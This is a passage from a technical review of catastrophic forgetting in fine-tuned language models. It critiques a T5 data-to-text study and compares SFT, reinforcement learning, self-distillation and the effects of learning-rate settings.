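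The result for augmentation needs another explanation, because many of the augmented model's sentences are plainly bad. The researchers list the five lowest-rated texts for each system on each dataset, 20 per system. Eight of the 20 from the model with no extension also appear word for word among the augmented model's 20. It is hard to believe that two separately trained models would both write "Jusuf Kalla is the his of the the this," though they might easily agree on a good sentence such as "The Dow is up 288.38 points, or 1%."

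The researchers noticed that the two systems' texts overlapped and took this as a sign of similar performance. But some texts that people rated as the unextended model's output may have come from the augmented one. One of them, in Dutch, says that the *lucht* (air) is north-easterly, although the record gives a wind direction. This looks like a faulty synonym replacement, and the augmented model makes the same mistake in two of its own lowest-rated texts. A mix-up would also explain why the two systems have the same fluency rating, 3.35, on WebNLG's food domain, although their BLEU scores there are 46.81 and 23.84.

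This is only an inference from the published examples and would need checking against the original output files. If it is right, the raters were partly comparing pseudo-labelling with augmentation rather than with plain fine-tuning. The benefit of pseudo-labelling could then be smaller than the ratings suggest, especially on WebNLG and E2E, where the unextended model had the higher BLEU score.

### More words, except on E2E

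The measures of diversity do not depend on the raters. The researchers took them from van Miltenburg, Elliott and Vossen (2018), in *Measuring the Diversity of Automatic Image Descriptions*. Word types are the different words in all of a model's output. The type-token ratio divides the number of different words by the total number of words, averaged here over stretches of 100 words. Coverage, as the researchers used it, is the share of the words in the original training and development data that reappear in the output. (Development data are examples that researchers set aside for choosing settings.)

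| Dataset | Measure | No extension | Augmentation | Pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACAPO, Dutch | Word types | 2,748 | 2,828 | 3,176 |
| | Type-token ratio | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| | Coverage | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| CACAPO, English | Word types | 3,502 | 3,797 | 3,709 |
| | Type-token ratio | 0.66 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| | Coverage | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| WebNLG | Word types | 2,136 | 2,311 | 2,404 |
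| | Type-token ratio | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| | Coverage | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| E2E | Word types | 120 | 223 | 115 |
| | Type-token ratio | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| | Coverage | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.07 |

Pseudo-labelling improved all three measures on three of the four datasets. It enlarged the vocabulary by 6% on English CACAPO, 13% on WebNLG and 16% on Dutch CACAPO. Coverage also generally rose as the researchers added more pseudo-labelled text, as one would expect if that text caused the improvement.

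On E2E, pseudo-labelling lowered all three measures even though it more than doubled the training set. The average sentence shrank from 28.6 to 23.2 words. The five lowest-rated descriptions all say that some place "is a restaurant that serves" some kind of food, and then give its location. Since E2E+ mostly repeats E2E's sentences with different names, this suggests that extra examples help only if they add new phrasing.

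Augmentation nearly doubled the vocabulary on E2E, but the new words were not always an improvement. One augmented description calls a family-friendly restaurant "fun - based" and places it in "the riverside strip". Such phrases can raise a count of word types just as good writing can.

These measures also overlap a good deal. When van Miltenburg and colleagues compared nine systems that describe images, word types and coverage ranked the systems in the same order. An improvement on both is therefore closer to one piece of evidence than two.

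A more serious limitation is that word counts measure only what van Miltenburg and colleagues call global diversity, the range of words across a whole body of output. Local diversity is the ability to describe the same thing in several ways. The earlier example with wordings A to D was about local diversity, and so is the claim that fitting one reference too tightly drives out the alternatives. A model could use 3,000 different words across a test set and still have only one way to express each record. The researchers would have had to sample several outputs per record to measure local diversity. Word counts also don't measure variety of meaning, although in this task the record is supposed to fix the meaning.

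### How faulty labels produced Samoan food

E2E is also where pseudo-labelling caused its strangest errors. van der Lee and colleagues measured the quality of the machine-made labels with F1, which combines precision (the share of extracted facts that are right) with recall (the share of the true facts that the model extracts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The labelling model had an F1 score of about 85 on E2E's own test sentences, but 57.30 on E2E+, where the names and foods were unfamiliar. Its precision on E2E+ was 54.07 and its recall 60.93, so nearly half of the facts in the new records were wrong and almost two in five of the true facts were missing.

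The generator then learned from these mismatched pairs. Suppose a text says that El Charro serves Timorese food, but the labelling model leaves the food out of the record. The generator trains on this pair, so it learns to mention a cuisine that the record does not contain.

Something like this seems to have happened. In one test record, the Cricketers was a highly rated, family-friendly coffee shop near Cafe Sicilia, but the model described it as a restaurant serving Samoan food, near the Cafe de Bruxelles. In other descriptions it invented Burmese, Burundian and Saint Helenian food. The researchers found that such cuisines occurred only in the added data, where they were common. Pseudo-labelling improved the correctness rating on every dataset except E2E, where the rating fell from 4.25 to 3.86, although the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

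Poor labels did not always do this much damage. The labelling model also had low F1 scores on two WebNLG domains, 52 on monuments and 39 on cities. Pseudo-labelling still raised the correctness rating for monuments from 2.80 to 5.83, while the rating for cities fell from 4.81 to 4.44. These F1 scores were measured on WebNLG's test sentences, so the labels on the added Wikipedia sentences may have been better or worse.

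The researchers could have separated the effect of bad labels from that of repetitive text by training a generator on the correct records, which they already needed to compute an F1 score on E2E+. If that generator still had a small vocabulary but no longer invented food, the bad labels would explain the inventions and the repetitive text would explain the lack of variety.

### Had the model forgotten anything?

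The researchers conclude that T5 suffers from catastrophic forgetting without extra data, and that semi-supervised learning can at least partly solve the problem. But they never tested any of T5's earlier abilities after fine-tuning. T5 can translate English into German when prompted, so they could easily have given each fine-tuned model the same sentences to translate and compared the results with those of the original.

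They relied instead on the share of "novel" words in the output, words that do not occur in the original training or development data. On WebNLG and E2E, the model with no extension used almost none. The researchers suggest it had forgotten the wider vocabulary of its pretraining.

| Dataset | Untrained weights | No extension | Augmentation | Pseudo-labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CACAPO, Dutch | 10% | 20% | 22% | 24% |
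| CACAPO, English | 3% | 20% | 24% | 22% |
| WebNLG | 4% | 2% | 15% | 8% |
| E2E | 1% | 0% | 3% | 3% |

A model that starts with untrained weights has no earlier vocabulary to forget, yet its share of novel words on WebNLG and E2E is about as low as a pretrained model's. Forgetting is therefore not needed to explain the low shares. Describing restaurants from a short list of attributes requires few new words.

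The higher figures after extension are no better evidence that the models remembered words from pretraining. The researchers counted a word as novel if it was missing from the original data, even for models trained on ten times as much, so a word learned from an added Wikipedia sentence counted. "Samoan" counted too, so the invented cuisines made the E2E output look more diverse. To show that a model had recovered words from pretraining, the researchers would also have had to exclude every word in the extended training set.

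The pattern across datasets is also evidence against the theory. If a tight fit to little data causes forgetting, novelty should be lowest on CACAPO, which has the fewest pairs, but it was by far the highest there. This is probably partly because the model copies new words from the record. Within English CACAPO, novelty was 31% for stock reports, which are full of company names and figures, and 14% for weather reports. In discussing the near-zero figures, the researchers suggest that forgetting may occur when a training set is "decently sized". This is hard to reconcile with their earlier argument that small datasets are the most prone to overfitting.

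Vocabulary size does not support the case for forgetting either. The fine-tuned T5 used more word types than the untrained model on every dataset except E2E. On English CACAPO it used 3,502, compared with the untrained model's 838, so it must have kept a good deal from pretraining. On E2E it used 120, compared with 176, but the untrained model's sentences there varied greatly in length, and the researchers suspect that much of its output was degenerate text.

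A small vocabulary is common even in models that had no broad knowledge of language to lose. Seven of the image-description systems that van Miltenburg and colleagues studied predate models such as T5 and learned in the standard way, by maximising the probability of reference descriptions. These seven used between 598 and 1,334 distinct words, while people describing the same images used about 9,200.

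### Signs of too little training

van der Lee and colleagues also offer a second diagnosis, which fits their results better. Many of the bad sentences repeat words or fall apart, such as one that reports "four injured injured injured". The researchers attribute these to underfitting, which means that the model has not yet learned its training examples well enough. They suggest that pseudo-labelling helped by reducing it.

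Underfitting is the opposite of the problem that semi-supervised data was supposed to solve. A model could in principle have both problems, for instance if it lost old behaviors before it learned the new task well. But if the extra data helped because the model had trained too little, the improvement isn't evidence that it had overfitted.

The training settings make underfitting plausible. The researchers used a learning rate of 0.00001, with two examples per step and 16 passes over the data (50 for Dutch). They used early stopping, which guards against overfitting by ending training when results on held-out data no longer improve. Kale and Rastogi fine-tuned T5-large on WebNLG with a learning rate 100 times higher and far larger batches. Their model scored 57.1 BLEU, compared with 47.91 in this study. The comparison is rough, because they trained one model on all domains and used a different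 data split.

Even with a much higher learning rate, their T5 kept abilities from pretraining that helped it write about subjects absent from the fine-tuning data. On those subjects, T5-large scored 52.8, while the best earlier system, which used no such pretraining, scored 38.9. Human judges found 90% of T5's descriptions of them accurate, against 66% for DualEnc, another earlier system.

The results for Dutch weather reports also suggest that the original model did not fit its data too tightly. Pseudo-labelling raised BLEU from 24.28 to 76.66, the largest improvement in the study, while the share of output texts that repeat a text from the original data word for word rose from about 1% to about 18%. If the original model had memorised too much, a remedy should have made it copy less. Weather reports are formulaic, and the original model apparently had not yet learned the formulas.

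Adding data also lengthened training, because the number of passes over the data stayed the same unless early stopping reduced it. Pseudo-labelling multiplied the number of pairs by 7.8 on Dutch CACAPO and 10.4 on English CACAPO, where BLEU rose, but only by 2.6 on WebNLG and 2.2 on E2E, where it fell. Longer training cannot fully explain these results, since augmentation multiplied every dataset by about 11 and lowered BLEU on three of them. But the study included no model trained on the original pairs for the same number of steps, so it cannot show how much of the benefit came from the new sentences.

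### A narrower case for machine-made data

The prediction that semi-supervised data would help small datasets most is the most direct test of whether too little data was the problem, and people's ratings did not support it. With pseudo-labelling, fluency rose by 1.19 points on Dutch CACAPO and 0.84 on English CACAPO, but also by 1.10 on WebNLG and 1.18 on E2E. Correctness improved most on WebNLG, which has about three times as many pairs as either half of CACAPO. Only BLEU and the other automatic measures of quality showed the expected advantage. The possible mix-up of outputs makes the ratings less reliable here, so the prediction may deserve another test.

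The strongest evidence for semi-supervised data comes from Dutch CACAPO, where pseudo-labelling improved BLEU, fluency, correctness and vocabulary, and the number of errors in the worst texts fell from 38 to 18. Any mix-up in the rated texts should not affect the BLEU and vocabulary scores. Developers therefore have good reason to try pseudo-labelling if they have a few thousand labelled pairs and plenty of similar, unlabelled human-written text. Replacing words with synonyms looks much less promising, and combining the two methods did no better than pseudo-labelling alone on most measures.

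Developers may now have less need for either method on this task. Priyanka and colleagues found that recent models, given a suitable prompt, score within a few BLEU points of a fine-tuned T5, and prompting a model without fine-tuning it avoids catastrophic forgetting.

Even the clearest improvements in this study could have come from learning the new task better, so testing whether overfitting causes forgetting in tasks that still require fine-tuning will take a different experiment. Researchers could train copies of one model for the same number of steps, some on the original pairs and others on the extended set, then test them all on translation or another skill from pretraining. If the copies trained on the extended set kept more of that skill, the added variety would be the reason.

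## The view that models forget because the training text is unlike their own output

Van der Lee and colleagues trained T5 on up to eleven times as much text, but people or BERT had written all of it. Several research groups argue that who wrote the text matters more than the amount. A model that learns from answers it would rarely give has to change many of its predictions, and some of those changes carry over to unrelated prompts. Learning from its own best answers should require smaller changes.

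### Reinforcement learning and SFT compared

Much of the evidence comes from comparing SFT with reinforcement learning, usually a version called GRPO. In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt and a program marks them right or wrong. Training then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama and Qwen models on one of three tasks: following explicit instructions, answering MMLU exam questions, or solving Countdown puzzles, which ask for an equation that reaches a target number. For SFT, the much larger Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote the answers, and the researchers kept only the correct ones. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average drop on the others, in percentage points. A negative drop means a slight improvement.

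| Model | Trained task | SFT (gain / drop) | GRPO (gain / drop) | REINFORCE (gain / drop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Instructions | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 | 17.8 / 7.7 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 | 8.6 / −0.1 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 | 7.5 / −0.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Instructions | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 | 5.7 / 2.9 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 | 6.4 / −0.6 |
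| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 | 11.9 / −0.1 |

REINFORCE, an older algorithm, does not compare each answer with the group's average. It usually learned less than GRPO but forgot almost as little, so that comparison can't be what protects the model from forgetting. GRPO also normally includes a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model, but removing it made little difference, except when Llama models trained on instructions. The most likely remaining explanation is that the model trains on text it wrote itself.

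The losses extended to ordinary conversation. Before training, the Llama model's answers to general chat prompts won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4's. That rate was 42.0% after reinforcement learning on Countdown and 0% after SFT on the same task. The zero suggests that the model treated every request as a number puzzle, so some of the abilities that SFT appeared to destroy were probably only suppressed.

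Reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than SFT, even though its objective seems more likely to cause it. SFT minimises forward KL, which penalises a model for giving too little probability to any reference answer, so it should keep the model's probability spread out. Reinforcement learning minimises a reverse KL, which allows a model to drop old answers altogether. Chen and colleagues compared the two in a simulation that used bell curves to represent old abilities and a new task. When the model had only one curve, forward KL caused slightly less forgetting, losing 0.64 of the overlap with the old abilities against 0.70 for reverse KL. When the model had two curves, reverse KL moved one to the new task and left the other largely intact, while forward KL lost 0.12 of the overlap. A language model can do many things at once, so the two-curve case is probably closer to reality. But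 even reverse KL began to cause forgetting when the new task was far enough from the old abilities.

### Distance from the starting model

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting. They tested a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry and tool use, and a robot-control model that learned to pick up a can. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved, so one badly chosen learning rate could not have produced the gap.

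They then looked for a quantity that would predict forgetting whatever the training method. The best they found was the KL divergence from the original model π₀ to the fine-tuned model π, averaged over prompts x from the new task:

E[KL(π₀(·|x) ‖ π(·|x))]

A developer can measure this without any data from the old tasks, which may be too numerous to test.

Retraining a language model hundreds of times takes a lot of compute, so the researchers built a smaller test. They trained a simple network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it only to tell even digits from odd ones. The network answered with a digit, and any digit with the same parity as the one in the image was correct. In one version of SFT, they labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1. In reinforcement learning, they accepted any correct digit. They measured forgetting on the clothing images.

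A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and runs with both training methods fell on the same curve. Measures of change in the weights explained 34% to 58%, and changes in the network's internal activity explained 52% to 55%. For language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

The most informative test used SFT alone. The digit task is simple enough that the researchers could calculate which correct labels were closest to the original network's predictions. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning did about as well as reinforcement learning. The choice of labels therefore mattered more than the algorithm. *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* draws a similar conclusion for models that handle both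 images and text.

The rule is less reliable outside this small experiment. When Chen and colleagues checked it on their own models, the correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was only 0.52. One Qwen model trained on MMLU had a divergence of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points on other tasks, while a Llama model trained on Countdown had a divergence of 70.6 and lost none. Differences between the tasks, such as the length of a typical answer, may explain some of this variation, but developers still cannot infer how much a model has forgotten from its divergence alone. Shenfeld and colleagues also do not know why a shift on the new task should damage performance on old ones.

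### Why a model that samples its own answers stays close

The four wordings from the earlier example can show why training on a model's own answers tends to keep it near its starting point. Suppose that A and D are now wrong and that B and C are right. The pretrained model gives B a probability of 0.3 and C a probability of 0.2. If it samples answers and trains only on the right ones, it sees B 60% of the time and C 40%. The divergence from this mixture to the pretrained model is

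0.6 log₂(0.6/0.3) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.2) = 1 bit

No other distribution that is always right is closer. SFT with C as the only reference trains the model toward a distribution 2.32 bits away, although B was also correct and the model gave it a higher probability than C.

*RL's Razor* proves that the kind of reinforcement learning that includes GRPO settles on the correct solution closest to the original model, under conditions that neural networks do not strictly meet. The proof measures divergence from the tuned model to the original, but divergence in the opposite order best predicted forgetting. In the digit experiment, the proof's order still explained 93% of the variation in forgetting, so the difference hardly mattered there.

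Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in making wrong answers less likely, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that this did not explain why it causes less forgetting. They trained models on chemistry questions with four methods. Sampling answers from the model and training only on the correct ones preserved old abilities about as well as GRPO did. Models forgot more when trained with ordinary SFT or with SimPO, which uses both right and wrong answers but takes them from other models.

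### When a model's own answers fail to protect it

Fine-tuning a model on its own answers can still cause severe forgetting, so closeness to the original model can't be all that matters. Chen and colleagues sampled answers from the model once, kept the correct ones and ran ordinary SFT on them. A 1-billion-parameter Llama model trained this way on MMLU lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 28.9 when a larger model had written the answers and 0.3 with GRPO.

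By the argument above, those self-written answers were the closest correct target available. The model must have overshot it, because its divergence from the original was 39.3, compared with 4.1 after GRPO. SFT probably kept raising the probability of the few answers in the sample, just as it did with C, which the pretrained model could also write. If so, the model fit a small set of texts closely, which suggests that the overfitting explanation is partly true even when the model wrote the texts.

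When Chen and colleagues had Qwen models write new answers at the start of each pass, SFT caused little or no forgetting and was at least as accurate as training on the larger model's answers. The new answers appear in roughly the proportions in which the model currently produces them, so the corrections mostly cancel out, except for those that favour right answers over wrong ones.

*Continually Post-Training Small Models via Synthetic Self-Distillation* (Koh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports better results with answers sampled only once. The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same mathematics prompts with three kinds of response: long reasoning by DeepSeek's R1, R1's final solutions without the reasoning, and the Qwen model's own correct solutions. Each set contained 2 million tokens. The model kept more of its coding ability and did better at mathematics when the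 text was closer to its own. In a separate comparison of 23 datasets of equal size, those that shifted the model more also tended to make it forget more, with a rank correlation of 0.85 in absolute value.

The three kinds of response differ in content and length as well as style, so the experiment doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of authorship. It is still one of the more direct tests of this view because it holds the prompts fixed. Differences in training settings may explain the contrast with Chen's result. *On-Policy Adaptation Mitigates Hyperparameter-Sensitive Forgetting in Vision-Language Models* reports that forgetting under SFT varied greatly with such settings, while forgetting under GRPO stayed low throughout.

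### Self-distillation fine-tuning

Reinforcement learning needs some way to score answers, but for many tasks a developer has only examples of good answers. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), a way to learn from these examples while still training on the model's own text.

The model first answers a prompt from the prompt alone. A copy of the model, the teacher, then receives the same prompt with the demonstration and an instruction to give its own response. The teacher computes the probability of every possible next token at each position in the first model's answer, without generating a response itself. Training moves the first model's probabilities towards the teacher's. The teacher's weights then move 1% to 5% of the way towards those of the updated model.

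With x as the prompt, c as the demonstration and y as the model's own answer, the loss is

L(θ) = KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π(·|x, c)) = E[Σₜ log (π_θ(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) / π(yₜ | x, c, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁))]

where the average is over answers y that the model itself samples. This is reverse KL, as the theory recommends. In practice, the researchers got the best results by computing the divergence at each token in the opposite order.

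In that version, the correction to each logit depends on p − q, as in SFT, but q is the teacher's probability for the token instead of 1 or 0. If the teacher has seen C as the demonstration and gives C a probability of 0.6 and A a probability of 0.2, the corrections stop when the model gives them the same probabilities. SFT would keep pushing C towards 1 and A towards 0.

SDFT works only if the teacher learns something from the demonstration without simply copying it. On tool use, the model solved 42% of the problems unaided and all of them when it was given the demonstration. The teacher was also 0.68 nats from the original model, closer than an SFT-trained model at 1.26 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

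The table gives accuracy on the new task, followed by average accuracy on six tests of older abilities, for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model.

| Method | Chemistry (new / old) | Tool use (new / old) | Medicine (new / old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| SFT | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| SFT, then on-policy repair | 66.0 / 60.2 | 63.1 / 63.7 | 35.6 / 62.6 |
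| SDFT | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

After SFT, the repair method trains the model to match the original model on general prompts. This recovered much of the lost performance, but SDFT caused less loss in the first place and taught the new tasks better. When the researchers trained one model on all three tasks in turn, SDFT preserved performance on the earlier tasks, whereas with SFT, performance on each task fell as soon as training on the next began.

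A further experiment fine-tuned Olmo-3-7B-Think, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on medical data that contained answers without reasoning. SFT cut the model's average response from 4,612 tokens to 3,273 and lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5%. SDFT shortened the average response less, to 4,180 tokens, and raised accuracy to 43.7%.

These results are impressive, but the researchers chose each method's settings by its score on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues blame that practice for much of the forgetting others attribute to SFT, and they repeated the comparison with SFT retuned. SDFT also takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. The model sometimes picks up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from its teacher, which had a text to refer to.

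### Rewriting the references first

Yang and colleagues proposed a simpler form of self-distillation in 2024. They gave the model each prompt with its reference answer and had it rewrite the answer in its own words. They then ran ordinary SFT on the rewritten answers instead of the originals.

In both methods, the teacher is a model that has seen the reference. But Yang's method fixes the training text before training starts and treats each token in it as the only right one. In SDFT, the student writes the text, so it changes as the student learns, and the teacher can show the student how to continue after a mistake. When Shenfeld and colleagues compared the approaches on tool use, SFT on the teacher's answers beat ordinary SFT but consistently did worse than SDFT.

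Small models may need the simpler method. SDFT relies on the teacher to make good use of a demonstration, and at 3 billion parameters it did worse than SFT in its inventors' chemistry test. Koh and colleagues found that only about 60% of small models' rewrites of tool-use demonstrations were correct. They therefore used a somewhat larger model from the same family and discarded any rewrite whose final answer did not match the reference.

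For models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, this raised average accuracy on the new tasks to 56.4%, compared with 52.2% for SFT and 44.1% for SDFT. Average scores on older abilities fell from 42.8% to 41.7% with the rewritten text, about 41.5% with SDFT and 40.5% with SFT. The differences in forgetting are small, partly because SFT caused little forgetting here. Rewrites by stronger models from other families were hardly closer to the student's own style than the original references were.

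### Tokens on which the model and the reference disagree

An answer from another source usually contains many tokens that the model would have chosen anyway. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning*, Diao, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that most of the harm comes from a minority of tokens they call confident conflicts, where the model strongly expects one token and the training text contains another. For example, the model may be about to write "ball" where the training text has "truncated icosahedron".

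Such a token has low probability, and the model's distribution at that point has low entropy. Low probability alone isn't enough to identify one, because a model that spreads its probability evenly over a hundred tokens gives the reference token only 0.01 without favoring any other. The researchers found a large cluster of confident conflicts in the SFT data but few in the reinforcement learning data, which the model writes itself.

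One test of this view excluded from the loss the tokens in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy. This nearly eliminated forgetting on the benchmarks tested. The result fits the view well, but the model also learned the new task less effectively, and a model that learns less may forget less for that reason alone. A stronger test would exclude an equal number of other low-probability tokens and compare forgetting at the same score on the new task.

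Diao and colleagues attribute the harm to the size of the gradient. The formula for the logits only partly supports this. If the model gives 0.97 to its top token and 0.01 to the reference token, the corrections are about −0.97 and +0.99. If it gives 0.01 to each of a hundred tokens, the reference token still gets +0.99, while every other token gets −0.01. The total correction, measured as the square root of the summed squares, is about 1.39 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The bigger difference is that the first correction falls heavily on a single confident prediction.

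Their proposed method keeps every token but weights its loss by the model's uncertainty:

L = −Σₜ H̃ₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here H̃ₜ is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens, divided by its largest possible value so it lies between 0 and 1. The weight would be about 0.43 for the pretrained model in the four-wordings example. It would be about 0.06 for the model after it was fitted closely to C, so a new reference that contradicted C would have little effect.

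The table compares the method with SFT on mathematics, again giving the new task first and then the average of three general tests.

| Model | Before | SFT | Entropy-adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 68.3 / 81.1 | 69.4 / 76.5 | 69.3 / 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 43.8 / 84.8 | 66.5 / 81.6 | 65.5 / 83.7 |
| GLM4-9B | 34.5 / 76.6 | 40.1 / 70.6 | 39.4 / 72.7 |

The 32-billion-parameter model is the best evidence, since it learned a great deal and still lost only 1.1 points on the general tests. Qwen3-4B learned almost nothing from either method. GLM4-9B lost 3.9 points even with the new weighting, so confident conflicts can't explain all of its forgetting.

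Other methods, such as DFT, weight tokens by probability alone. DFT gives less weight to low-probability tokens, which also suppresses much of what is new. With DFT, the 32-billion-parameter model scored only 55.3 in mathematics, and its general score fell to 80.7, slightly below the SFT result. Entropy weighting has a similar drawback in principle, because when a model is confident about something false, the correction is a confident conflict and gets little weight.

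### Forgetting within reinforcement learning

A model trained on its own text can still forget what it learned earlier in the same training run. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems during reinforcement learning on a fixed set of puzzles, mathematics or coding tasks. It compared the model's success rate on each problem with its best earlier rate on that problem. A model that solves a problem 20% of the time at first, 80% at its peak and 50% at the end has gained 60 percentage points and then lost 30.

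The losses were often large. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 28.2 points in mathematics on this measure but had lost 17.5 of them by the end of training. Both figures may be too high, because the measure uses the model's best result on each problem during training, and some of those results will be lucky. But the final score also rose, from 34.4% to 41.3%, when the researchers mixed earlier correct answers back into training.

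They traced part of the problem to the order of the text. As a model improves, the problems it can learn from change, and so do the answers it writes. They collected the successful answers from reinforcement learning runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting model, once in the original order and once shuffled. The original order caused more forgetting in all six comparisons. A Llama model learning to code lost 12.4 points with the original order and 4.3 with the shuffled one. The text and settings were identical, so forgetting must depend on more than who wrote the training data.

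This does not contradict Chen and colleagues, who tested abilities outside the trained task, because a model could keep its general knowledge while forgetting how to solve particular puzzles. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) is a more direct challenge. In its experiments, on-policy self-distillation sped up learning in the new domain but did not prevent forgetting, and it sometimes collapsed on unfamiliar material.

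### Learning what the model does not know

A model cannot sample an answer it lacks the knowledge to give. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) trained three models on questions about news more recent than their original training data. "Old" in the table is the average score on five general tests.

| Model | Before (new / old) | SFT (new / old) | SDFT (new / old) |
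|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.5 / 64.4 | 36.8 / 57.4 | 10.3 / 59.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1.0 / 62.0 | 35.5 / 54.7 | 7.8 / 57.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3 / 66.0 | 48.3 / 60.5 | 5.8 / 65.1 |

SDFT forgot less in every case, but this means little because it also learned very little. Zhu and colleagues think it learned so little because the model's early attempts were mostly wrong, and a teacher's feedback on wrong answers is poor guidance.

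The original SDFT paper had reported the opposite. After learning about natural disasters of 2025 through SDFT, a model answered 89% of questions fully correctly, compared with 80% after SFT. The teacher in that experiment received both the relevant article and the answer. The score fell to 75% when the teacher received only the article, and was lower still when it received only the answer. Zhu's teacher received only the answer, which may explain some of the disagreement. The two studies also used different models and questions, so the disagreement remains partly unexplained.

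SDFT had mixed results on tool use, where the models already had some skill. With Qwen3-4B, it scored about two points below SFT on the new task (60.8% against 62.9%) but kept more of the old abilities (60.4% against 57.0%). With Qwen3-8B, the new-task scores were again close, but SDFT forgot more than SFT, mainly because the model became much worse at following instructions. The Llama model ended up worse at tool use than it was before fine-tuning.

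Zhu and colleagues suggest keeping SDFT's teacher but applying it to the reference answer, so the student doesn't have to generate any text. Their method usually learned the new task better than SFT did, with slightly less forgetting. On tool use, the smallest Qwen model scored 59.7 on old abilities with both their method and SFT, and 61.7 with SDFT. The softer targets alone did not reduce forgetting in that case, although SDFT also learned less of the new task.

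### Which machine-made data should protect a model

On this view, forgetting depends on who wrote the responses. People wrote most of the responses in van der Lee's pseudo-labelled pairs, which may have taught T5 to write better but gave it no practice at its own ways of writing. A model should forget less if the developer instead collects prompts without answers, has the model answer them, and trains it on the answers that pass some check. The model should also write new answers from time to time, since Chen's models forgot a great deal when they trained on a single batch of answers.

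Varied text from other sources is riskier. Ten paraphrases by an unrelated model may all contain tokens where the student strongly predicts something else. Their variety would make it harder for the student to memorise one wording, but training on them could still change the student a great deal. If the developer needs another model to write the text, Koh's results favour one closely related to the student over a stronger, unrelated one.

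However, a model's own answers contain little that it does not already know. To teach the model new facts, the developer has to draw on outside text, and rewriting that text in the model's style can remove only the mismatch in wording.

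## The view that forgetting comes mostly from training settings

Every comparison of SFT with on-policy training depends on training settings, mainly the learning rate and the batch size. The batch size is the number of examples in each step, so smaller batches mean more steps per pass over the data. Developers usually keep the combination that scores best on the new task. Joshi and colleagues argue that choosing settings this way causes much of the forgetting that others blame on SFT itself.

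### The same training data with gentler settings

They worked mainly with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model that Shenfeld and colleagues had used. They trained it on one of three new tasks: answering chemistry questions (2,674 training examples), choosing the right call to a software tool (4,046) or answering US bar exam questions (1,501). They then measured how well it kept its earlier abilities in nine categories: coding, following instructions, factuality, general knowledge, common sense, identifying what pronouns refer to, mathematics, refusing harmful requests, and resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's safety training. For SFT they tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes, with two passes over the data and three runs of each combination.

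In a rerun of Shenfeld's tool-use experiment, which measured six of the old abilities, two SFT settings taught the task about equally well. The gentler setting scored 1.03 percentage points lower on tool use, which is one question on the 97-question test, and kept 9.27 points more of the old abilities.

| Run | Learning rate, batch size | Tool use | Following instructions | Coding | General knowledge | Average of six old abilities |
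|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | | 41.2 | 73.3 | 64.0 | 71.8 | 65.0 |
| SFT | 0.00005, 64 | 67.4 | 40.1 | 47.4 | 70.5 | 54.3 |
| SFT | 0.00001, 16 | 66.3 | 69.9 | 61.2 | 71.6 | 63.5 |
| SDFT | 0.00001, 64 | 67.4 | 69.1 | 65.4 | 71.6 | 64.4 |

General knowledge hardly changed in any of these runs. Across all three tasks, the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests that require free-form answers but by only 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests, so a researcher who used only multiple-choice tests would have missed most of the damage.

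Shenfeld's group had also searched for good settings, but tried only the learning rates 0.000005, 0.00001 and 0.00005. In Joshi's finer search, the model learned tool use best with SFT at 0.00002, where it lost only 2.8 points across the nine old abilities. The coarse search may therefore partly explain the forgetting that Shenfeld's group reported. Joshi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the full extent of that forgetting, and don't know why.

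Their reruns of experiments by Chen and colleagues are stronger evidence, because the gap between SFT and reinforcement learning was much larger there. The table gives the gain on the new task and the average drop on the others. The harsher settings follow Chen's released code.

| Model and new task | SFT, harsher (gain / drop) | SFT, gentler (gain / drop) | GRPO (gain / drop) |
|---|---|---|---|
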